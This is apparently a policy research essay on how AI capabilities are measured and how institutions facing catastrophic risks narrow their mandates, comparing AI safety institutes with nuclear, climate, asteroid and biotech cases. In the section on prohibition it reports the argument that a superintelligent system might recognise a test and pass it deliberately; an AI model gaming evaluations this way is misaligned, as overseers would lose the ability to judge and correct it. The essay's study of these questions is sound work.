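METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

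The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so they were becoming too short to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that spring, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The interval was so wide that it was hard to tell whether a model had already reached that level.

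New tasks can change the results even for models that have not changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised both the tasks and the testing software, and GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The IPCC's estimate of methane's global warming potential also changed when it was revised, but physicists agree on what they are estimating, and there is less agreement about what AI tests measure.

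The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, so a reported 10 hours might be anything from about 4 to 23. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the scores by the same amount leaves the ratio between an old score and a new one unchanged. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out this way. It could arise if METR had hired stronger people to attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

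A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to study how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take a human 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily among shorter and longer ones. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that a score may reliably rank two models without showing how much better one is. This makes it harder for governments to estimate from test scores how many years they have to prepare.

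### Easy to check, hard to judge

Most of these tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in programming and mathematics, and these subjects are also the easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

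METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures may not last.

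In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares extrapolated benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which starts from a different index of model ability and converts it to METR's scale. But some of the gap is probably real, because an employee's task depends on half-finished code, old decisions and colleagues' preferences, while a test has to be self-contained.

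One way to avoid these problems is to study what AI does inside a company instead of using artificial tasks. METR tried this at Anthropic in October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America describes the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out. That is better than publishing nothing, but other researchers can't repeat the assessment.

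For these reasons, a test score is a much weaker proxy for risk than the percentage of asteroids found, which is used directly in calculating risk. Whether a capable model causes a catastrophe also depends on whether someone uses it to cause one or it acts on its own, and on whether defences work. A cyber score measures only the model's ability, and there is no agreed way to estimate the other factors.

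### Measurement becomes the name

Despite these difficulties, governments have made measurement the official purpose of their cooperation on AI risk. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. In a press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities", so that the science of measurement can keep pace with the technology.

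The trade publication MLex reported the network's new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In the press release, British officials justified the work by the need for public trust, which they said would help people adopt AI and create jobs, and did not mention any danger. The British and American members had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, so the network may have done the same to keep the Americans comfortable. No member has said so publicly, and the stated reason is at least consistent with the network's activity since it began, which was exchanging evaluation methods.

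Its output since then has been technical. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in summer 2026 and finished a first guide to good practice. The guide advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and getting a model to perform at its best. Canada's institute, which still has "safety" in its name, argued for publishing as much as possible about tests while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. The French institute recommended that testers with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

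That is good advice, and much of the guide covers weaknesses that make present scores hard to interpret. It is also a clear example of narrowing. The network's old name referred to a goal, so a critic could ask whether AI was any safer. Now that it is named for a method, the network can succeed at measurement even if AI becomes more dangerous.

### Harms that a model test can't see

Critics of model testing all complain that the institutes are working on the wrong thing, but they disagree about what should be done instead. Some want testers to look at more harms, some want to prohibit the technology, and others want to prepare society for it. A government could satisfy any one of these groups completely without easing the concerns of the other two.

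The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both criticised the British institute's turn to security, are concerned with harms that people already suffer and with the power of AI companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in a 2024 study of model evaluation that such tests are not enough to establish whether a product is safe for people in the real world. If a welfare office uses a model to reject claims, the harm depends on the office's data, its staff and whether claimants can appeal, none of which is part of the model. AI Now argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the control a few companies have over AI is itself a central problem. Safety tests don't measure that control, so a company's models could pass every test while the company came to dominate computing, news and office work.

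The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 that AI systems deepen discrimination. The government missed its November deadline to reply.

Most of these harms could not become catastrophic, but both sides tend to draw too sharp a line between present and catastrophic harm. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) gives an example of existing harm from AI, a false intelligence report, that could have escalated into war. The danger came from an AI system that was worse than its users believed. Tests for dangerous abilities would miss this problem, although reliability tests might detect it. Concentrated power could also contribute to catastrophe if a company or government with far better AI than anyone else used it to escape checks from elections, courts and rivals.

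### The case for prohibition

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, and its argument rests on the limits of testing. Testers can examine a system only after somebody has built it, and a system much cleverer than its testers might recognise the test and pass it deliberately. If the testers then wrongly declared it safe, people might not be able to correct the mistake. On this view, better tests are welcome but cannot solve the problem, so it is more sensible not to build superintelligence.

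On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in Britain. Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists signatories from most of the main parties, including 15 former ministers, as well as a former head of the civil service.

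The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report. Breese reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a large language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, an AI lawyer, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on copied material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that does not amount to a ban on training models.

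Narayan's answer also missed the point of the letter. If Britain cannot build superintelligence, it would lose little from a ban, and the danger would come from systems that companies build in other countries. That is why the signatories also asked for an international agreement.

A better objection is that enforcing a ban would still require someone to measure what a model can do. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban with prison terms of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares these to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. If the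 definition is that broad, prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge. If it is narrower, inspectors would have to decide whether an unfinished model was about to meet it, using tests that are worst at showing that a capability is absent.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could avoid much of the difficulty of measuring it by limiting computing power, which inspectors can count more easily. But computing power is also a proxy, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban had a similar problem verifying underground explosions, and left them out of the treaty. Still, a rough limit set well below the dangerous level may be safer than a precise test at the edge of it, and the case for a ban does not depend on measuring superintelligence accurately.

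### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for shifting attention from the model to the society around it. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today".

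The argument depends on a prediction that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they do, holding back one dangerous model delays the threat only until another developer releases a similar one. A hospital that has repaired its software, keeps offline copies of its records and has practised working without computers is better protected against all such models, including those that no institute has tested.

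The British institute's spending gives some support to the charge of neglect, because its fund for alignment research has grown to more than three times what it announced in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI. But the institute also measures AI's progress in cyber skills, partly so that the National Cyber Security Centre can advise businesses, and it urges businesses to strengthen their defences now. This testing supports resilience because defenders need to know which threats to prepare for.

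Kapoor and colleagues also support testing. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, and plan frequent tests of open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by AI agents. They want to use such tests for early warning of AI that can automate AI research.

The argument for resilience is much stronger for some dangers than others. Backups and spare capacity limit the damage from a cyberattack, and good public health systems would help against a man-made epidemic. It is harder to say what would make a society resilient to a system that is better than people at strategy and can respond to whatever they prepare. Supporters of a ban think this is the case that matters. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone would overcome every practical obstacle, and no existing test can settle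 the disagreement.

### Attaching consequences to a score

The best argument for model testing is that none of the alternatives works well without it. A government that wants to ban a system, regulate a company or warn hospitals has to know roughly what AI can do, and is in a stronger position if it doesn't have to take a developer's word. Shared methods also let one country's testers check another's results. AISI's cyber trend and METR's software trend turned out to be close, which made it harder for a sceptical minister to dismiss either as a product of how it was measured.

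Measurements can also trigger binding rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models on grounds that include their results in capability tests. The operation count is a crude proxy, but developers can calculate it before training starts, and the tests let officials identify models that are more capable than the count suggests.

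Tests are bad at proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a rule can account for this by requiring safeguards until the ability is ruled out. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that the model would. Anthropic wrote that rule for itself, however, and can change it.

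The French institute's question about which results would change a decision is worth asking about AISI's cyber measure. The measure has informed advice to businesses and a warning to the prime minister, but British law doesn't set a task length, whether 16 minutes or 12 hours, at which a developer must delay a release.

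## What explains the differences between the cases

In all eight cases people dropped part of the issue, but who dropped it, why, and what happened to the fear afterwards differed considerably.

| Case | Original fear | Proxy measure | Main omissions | Who decided | Catastrophic framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Epidemics or cancers from altered bacteria | Levels of containment | Weapons, changes to human heredity | Scientists who organised Asilomar | Faded, then returned in 2024 with mirror life |
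| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | Tests, then launchers | Abolition, underground tests, multiple warheads | Governments, with their strategists and armed forces | Faded after 1963, returned around 1980 and again after 2013 |
| Climate convention | "Dangerous" interference with the climate | Tonnes of CO2e | Fossil fuel supply, for many years adaptation | Governments | Survived |
| IPCC | Harm second only to nuclear war | Degrees of warming, centimetres of sea level | Fast ice loss, very high warming, social collapse | Authors for ice, governments for temperatures | Partly returned in 2021 |
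| Asteroids | An impact that ends civilisation | Share of asteroids found | Long-period comets | Astronomers, then Congress | Survived |
| British AI institute | Weapons, loss of control, social harms | Length of cyber tasks | Bias, freedom of speech | Ministers | Survived, and reached the prime minister in 2026 |
| American AI centre | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Test scores | Existing social harms and, officially, loss of control | The president's appointees | Mostly gone from official language |
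| International AI network | Unsafe advanced AI | None of its own | Safety as a stated aim | Member governments | Absent from its new name and official justification |

The fear of catastrophe survived or came back in six of the eight cases. The two exceptions are recent and depend heavily on the goodwill of the American government.

### Survival and sponsors

If institutions narrow their work to survive, the narrowing should follow a threat and remove whatever provoked it. The American AI centre fits this pattern best. Its staff faced job cuts in early 2025, and by June its mission no longer included the subjects the new administration disliked. But the commerce secretary made that change, as a minister had made the British one, and neither needed the officials' agreement.

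In other cases, the narrowing came before there was much of an institution to protect. Asilomar's organisers set weapons aside when the committee they had asked for was only four months old, and American strategists gave up on abolition before the United States had an arms control agency. After opponents attacked the IPCC over Himalayan glaciers, its next report raised the top of its sea-level range, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Narrowing also gave institutions little protection. The American centre still lost two directors, and the British institute still lost access to new models for a time.

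The evidence counts against the theory that institutions openly retreat when threatened, but it is little help in judging whether officials censor themselves. An official who expects trouble may never propose the study that would cause it, which leaves no threat or order for historians to find. One IPCC contributor did say that attacks on a colleague had made later authors more careful.

Orders from ministers and funders explain more. If these orders set a body's scope, the scope should change when its sponsors change or want something new, even if nobody has threatened the body. This happened at both AI institutes and in the talks on launchers. Such orders also explain why the IPCC wrote so much about 1.5°C. The ice-sheet estimates of 2007 don't fit this explanation, because scientists chose them. Asilomar doesn't fit either, unless Susan Wright is correct that its organisers were defending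 a decision NIH had already made.

Sponsors also widen mandates, as Congress did when it told NASA to look for smaller asteroids. Sponsors' decisions explain only part of the differences, since public bodies usually do what their sponsors authorise. The subjects that sponsors cut explain more. Both superpowers' armed forces wanted to keep testing underground and to put more warheads on their missiles. Fossil fuel exporters could block climate decisions, and the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. Research on bias would have annoyed the Trump administration. In each case, a powerful group had a reason to want the subject left out. Comets are the exception, since nobody profits from them and astronomers left them out because no survey could catalogue them.

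### What people can count

Limits on measurement could narrow an issue without any pressure from people in authority. If so, the subjects that drop out should be the ones that are hard to measure, and they should return when the methods improve. Fast ice loss fit this pattern between the IPCC's 2007 and 2013 reports. Arms control changed in a similar way but more slowly, moving from silos that satellites could photograph to warheads that inspectors could count.

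Other omissions were easy to measure. Norway's oil exports can be measured far more accurately than the methane from its cows, but the national emissions inventory counts the methane and leaves out the burning of the exported oil. Researchers had been testing software for bias for years when British ministers removed bias from the institute's work, while loss of control, which nobody can measure properly, remained.

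Multiple warheads are a mixed case, because limits on them were hard to verify, but that difficulty also suited two governments that did not want to give the weapons up. Nobody could count the warheads from space, but each side could watch the other's missile tests, so a ban on testing them would have been at least partly enforceable. In 1970 the Americans demanded inspections on Soviet soil as part of such a ban, and the Soviet counter-proposal did not cover testing.

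Measurement therefore seems to determine the form an issue takes once sponsors have decided roughly what they will accept. It matters more where experts are freer to decide for themselves, as they were with ice sheets and comets.

### Fears that faded

A body may also stop working on a danger because it turned out to be small. If so, the evidence should come before the body scales back its work, and the same fear should not return. Recombinant DNA fits fairly well, because specialists had largely stopped expecting epidemics before NIH loosened its rules, and that worry has not returned; the alarm of 2024 was about a different organism. Climate modellers dropped their most coal-heavy future after coal use levelled off. The asteroid survey differs slightly, because astronomers reduced the estimated risk by finding the asteroids.

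Learning that a danger is small can explain why people stopped fearing one kind of accident, but it does not justify everything else that was dropped from the agenda at the same time. Asilomar's organisers left out biological weapons without any evidence that the danger was small. The explanation also fails for nuclear weapons, since the superpowers had far more warheads in 1986 than in 1963, and for AI, where the British institute's directors have become more worried because of its own measurements.

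The last possibility is that public attention would have fallen whatever the institutions did. This clearly explains part of the decline after the 1963 test ban, when campaigners were exhausted and the Vietnam War was about to dominate the news. But if it were the full explanation, attention and institutional work should either decline together or be unrelated. The asteroid programme grew with very little public interest. British ministers narrowed the AI institute's remit in the week of a world summit on AI, when attention was high, and interest in AI's dangers rose through 2026 while the American centre was shrinking.

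A fall in attention may still help sponsors, as it did when nuclear testing moved underground. Attention better explains how much a government can get away with than what it wants.

### Protest groups that won

Research on protest movements covers many more cases and tests whether narrow demands and formal organisation help a cause. It studies outsiders who challenge an institution, so it cannot show directly how an agency changes from within.

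The best-known study is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American groups, selected at random from hundreds that were active between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, explains how Gamson defined success. One test was whether a group's opponents came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The other was whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Together they give four outcomes:

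| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not accept it | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation here means that a group gained acceptance but no advantages, which is narrower than Selznick's use of the term. It was uncommon, since 20 of the 25 groups that gained acceptance also gained advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 groups that did not gain acceptance. This counts against the view that acceptance is usually a substitute for results.

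Gamson's finding is less awkward than it looks, however. Critics pointed out that a large proportion of his sample were trade unions, and recognition by the employer is close to a union's main goal. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) says the study counted a group as successful if it won most or all of the advantages it sought, which 49 percent did. A group could therefore count as a success after reducing its demands, which is what critics of standing bodies object to.

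Gamson also found that groups with a single demand did better than those with several, and that bureaucratic, centralised and united groups did better than loose or divided ones. He printed the complete data in his book, so other sociologists could reanalyse it. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews the long argument that followed.

In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) weighed several causes of success at once. The most important factor was whether a group wanted to replace or destroy an established group, and groups that did usually failed. The next most important were the number of its allies, its freedom from factions, and whether its goals were specific and limited. In 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross likewise found that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or the situation. In 1992 Scott Frey and colleagues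 reanalysed three versions of the sample and again found that groups were less likely to succeed if they had factions or aimed to displace an opponent.

Jack Goldstone disagreed with nearly all of this in 1980. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether groups succeeded and were unrelated to when they succeeded. He thought broad national crises mattered instead. His view fits the timing of the British directors' letter on AI better than it fits the letter's content.

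The result about displacement is probably the most useful for catastrophic risks. Abolishing nuclear weapons, closing oil fields and banning superintelligence would each end a large part of some powerful organisation's business. Reviewing gene therapy as well as bacteria would not, and NIH's committee did both for decades. Broad agendas may therefore fail mainly because of particular demands in them. If so, critics and defenders of narrowing are both wrong to assume that an issue must be narrow to last in an institution.

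### The case against organising

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied the movements of unemployed workers and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. Poor people have little money and few friends in government, but institutions depend on them to work, pay rent and obey the law. Piven and Cloward argue that poor people win concessions by withdrawing that cooperation during the short periods when they are angry enough to do it, and that their leaders waste these periods. A passage quoted by The New York Review of Books describes the leaders as "preoccupied with trying to build and sustain embryonic formal organizations" while the protest is at its height.

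In an earlier book the two had argued that governments expand welfare to restore order and usually cut it back once the unrest ends. Studies of the American riots of the 1960s have not settled whether this is right. Giugni's 1998 review describes one study that found more spending on controlling rioters than on helping them, and another that found the riots had a positive effect on policies that redistribute income.

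Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* makes the good objection that support from third parties mattered more than the level of protest. Several of the cities with the most generous relief, such as Rochester and Buffalo, do not appear in Piven and Cloward's discussion of protest.

Their argument describes part of the nuclear story well. Organisers of the Freeze became lobbyists, and the House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution but also voted money for a new missile. But most people who fear a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe have no cooperation to withdraw, and a million of them can march through New York without delaying the production of warheads. The closest parallel to such a withdrawal among the eight cases is the pause of 1974, when the biologists whose work caused the alarm stopped doing some of it. They were not poor, and they went back to work under rules they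 had largely written themselves. Still, their refusal produced an agreement in months, while the disarmament talks had gone on for decades.

Daniel Cress and David Snow's (2000) comparison of 15 homeless people's organisations in eight American cities suggests that both sides are right, in different places. According to Fuller's summary, some of the successful organisations were disruptive and had allies on the city council, while others avoided disruption but worked in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both council allies and a responsive city, its tactics made no difference. A standing body can therefore help a cause even if its own staff are timid, because it gives outsiders somewhere to take a complaint. The American critics of the AI centre's silence, for example, could ask about its office, compare its budget and quote its mission statement.

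### When joining the state pays

Gamson stopped recording outcomes soon after each challenge ended. John Dryzek and four colleagues followed environmental movements in the United States, Norway, Germany and Britain for about thirty years, so they could see what happened after governments let campaigners take part in policymaking.

*Environmental transformation of the state* (Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues, 2002) starts from two older movements that went from confronting the state to having a place at its centre. Merchants and manufacturers succeeded because the state was coming to need economic growth. Organised workers succeeded later because the state needed to make capitalism acceptable and could do so by reducing its instability and inequality. In general, a movement gains from inclusion when its aim fits something the state has to do anyway. Without that fit, campaigners get meetings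 and consultations but little influence over important decisions.

The four countries treated their movements differently. The American government was open to any group that could lobby. Norway went further by funding environmental organisations and giving them seats on official committees. Germany long kept activists at a distance, and they built research institutes, local campaigns and a Green party outside the established system. British governments were sometimes hostile, especially under Margaret Thatcher.

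Dryzek, Downes and colleagues (2003), in *Green States and Social Movements*, judge that the United States led around 1970, that Norway then overtook it, and that Germany was ahead by the time they wrote, while Britain had lagged throughout. The early American lead fits their condition, because the Nixon administration faced mass protests over Vietnam and had good reason to satisfy a movement whose demands it could meet. That incentive faded with the protests, but the movement kept lobbying. In Germany, environmentalists were excluded from government, which kept a critical movement alive outside it until officials and companies began to see clean technology as a source of growth. Dryzek and colleagues conclude that a green state is possible only if environmentalists confront the government as well as work with it.

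This account is persuasive but has two weaknesses. First, the ranking did not last. Britain passed a binding climate law in 2008 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, while Germany still burns coal. Second, analysts may be tempted to infer a state's core interests from which movements succeeded, which makes the condition true by definition. Even people who use the theory disagree about which interests are core. *Renewable Energy*, a Virginia Tech thesis on California and Germany, uses a list of five and disputes the suggestion that environmental conservation has become a sixth.

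The condition explains much of the table if applied with some care. Every state wants to protect itself from attack, so abolishing its strongest weapons conflicts with a core interest, but stopping fallout does not. The same interest helps to explain why AI-assisted cyberattacks have a secure place on both the British and American agendas, while bias does not. Cheap solar power has made part of climate policy compatible with growth, but phasing out oil exports still conflicts with growth in Norway.

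However, a fit with national security has drawbacks that Dryzek's condition does not cover. As the American government took more control over advanced AI in 2026, it also restricted what its testers could publish, so outsiders knew less about the danger once it had become a core concern of the state.

### A short list that grew longer

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best counterexample to the idea that a narrow start permanently limits an issue. The September 1987 treaty covered eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and countries promised to halve their use by the end of the century. The treaty only capped the other three, which were halons used in fire extinguishers. At the time, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

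The negotiators expected to learn more, so they required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without new ratification, but adding a chemical takes a formal amendment. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries. The treaty now covers nearly a hundred substances. Since 2016 these have included HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. One of them is HFC-23, which once earned factories many carbon credits. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

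Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. A small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and the largest producer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But the climate convention's members still need consensus for almost every decision, and better voting rules would have helped them even though their problem is harder.

### What seems to make the difference

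The most important difference between the cases is how closely the proxy follows the danger. Astronomers could concentrate for twenty years on the percentage of large asteroids found and still reduce the risk of extinction, because the undiscovered asteroids are part of that risk. The ozone treaty's measure also follows the danger closely, since it weights each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Nuclear negotiators concentrated on launchers, which allowed the number of warheads to double. The ability to widen a mandate matters almost as much, because it allows a poor proxy to be replaced. The nuclear treaties eventually replaced theirs, but decades too late to prevent the build-up.

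The British and American national AI bodies started within a day of each other with similar purposes, and the clearest difference between them is freedom to publish. The British institute publishes the trends it finds, and its directors' warning appeared on the government's website the day after they sent it. The American centre has published little about American models since June 2026. But the British institute also has about eight times the budget and a prime minister who wanted to hear about the problem, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of publishing.

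The evidence that secure funding explains the differences is weaker than one might expect. UNEP regularly criticises the governments that pay for it. The asteroid search cut the estimated risk by more than nine-tenths on a few million dollars a year from Congress. Lack of money did delay the search's space telescope, and NIH closed its advisory committee on new biotechnologies just when mirror life needed attention. Funding seems to affect how fast a body works and whether it exists, more than how honestly it describes the danger.

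Outsiders applied pressure in nearly every case where an issue widened again. Small island states pushed for the 1.5°C goal, researchers and campaigners exposed the HFC-23 credits, and governments without nuclear weapons obtained a new UN study of nuclear war. Outsiders can also help by being more extreme than the institution. Fuller describes research by Herbert Haines on the American civil rights movement, in which the arrival of more confrontational groups in the early 1960s made the older NAACP look moderate. Donations to the NAACP rose tenfold over the following years, and its goals became more radical. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence may be helping the British institute in a similar way, because independent testing looks modest next to prohibition, but there is no direct evidence of this yet.

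### How little eight cases can prove

A body can have or lack each of five features, which makes 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Several features also occur together, as publishing and money do in Britain. With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all but hard to test whether it is true, and Goldstone and Gamson could not agree even with 53 cases.

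The cases are also not independent. Climate negotiators borrowed from arms control, and the British, American and international AI bodies all dropped "safety" from their names within ten months. Those three name changes may have been one political event, which would leave closer to six independent cases than eight.

Selection bias is a worse problem. Kolb complains in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars prefer to study strong and successful movements. For example, they have often compared countries with large movements against nuclear power and seldom included those with weak ones, so they can hardly tell whether a movement's strength matters. The eight cases here have a similar bias, because each left behind an institution that lasted long enough to attract critics. Alarms that produced no institution, or only one that closed within a year, cannot appear in the table, although they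 would be the best evidence on whether narrowing helps an institution last.

Even the entries in the table involve judgement. Kolb describes two studies of whether civil rights protest helped bring about American laws on equal employment. One measured how many members of Congress sponsored the bills and found no effect. The other measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. Similarly, a researcher could reach different conclusions about whether a catastrophic framing has "survived" depending on whether they look at speeches, budgets or the subjects of experiments.

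A better test would copy Gamson's method. Researchers would list several hundred scientific warnings of mass death from the past eighty years, draw a random sample, and follow each one whether or not an institution took it up. The sample could then include fears that never got their own treaty or agency, such as the fear around 2000 that self-copying nanomachines might consume the living world.
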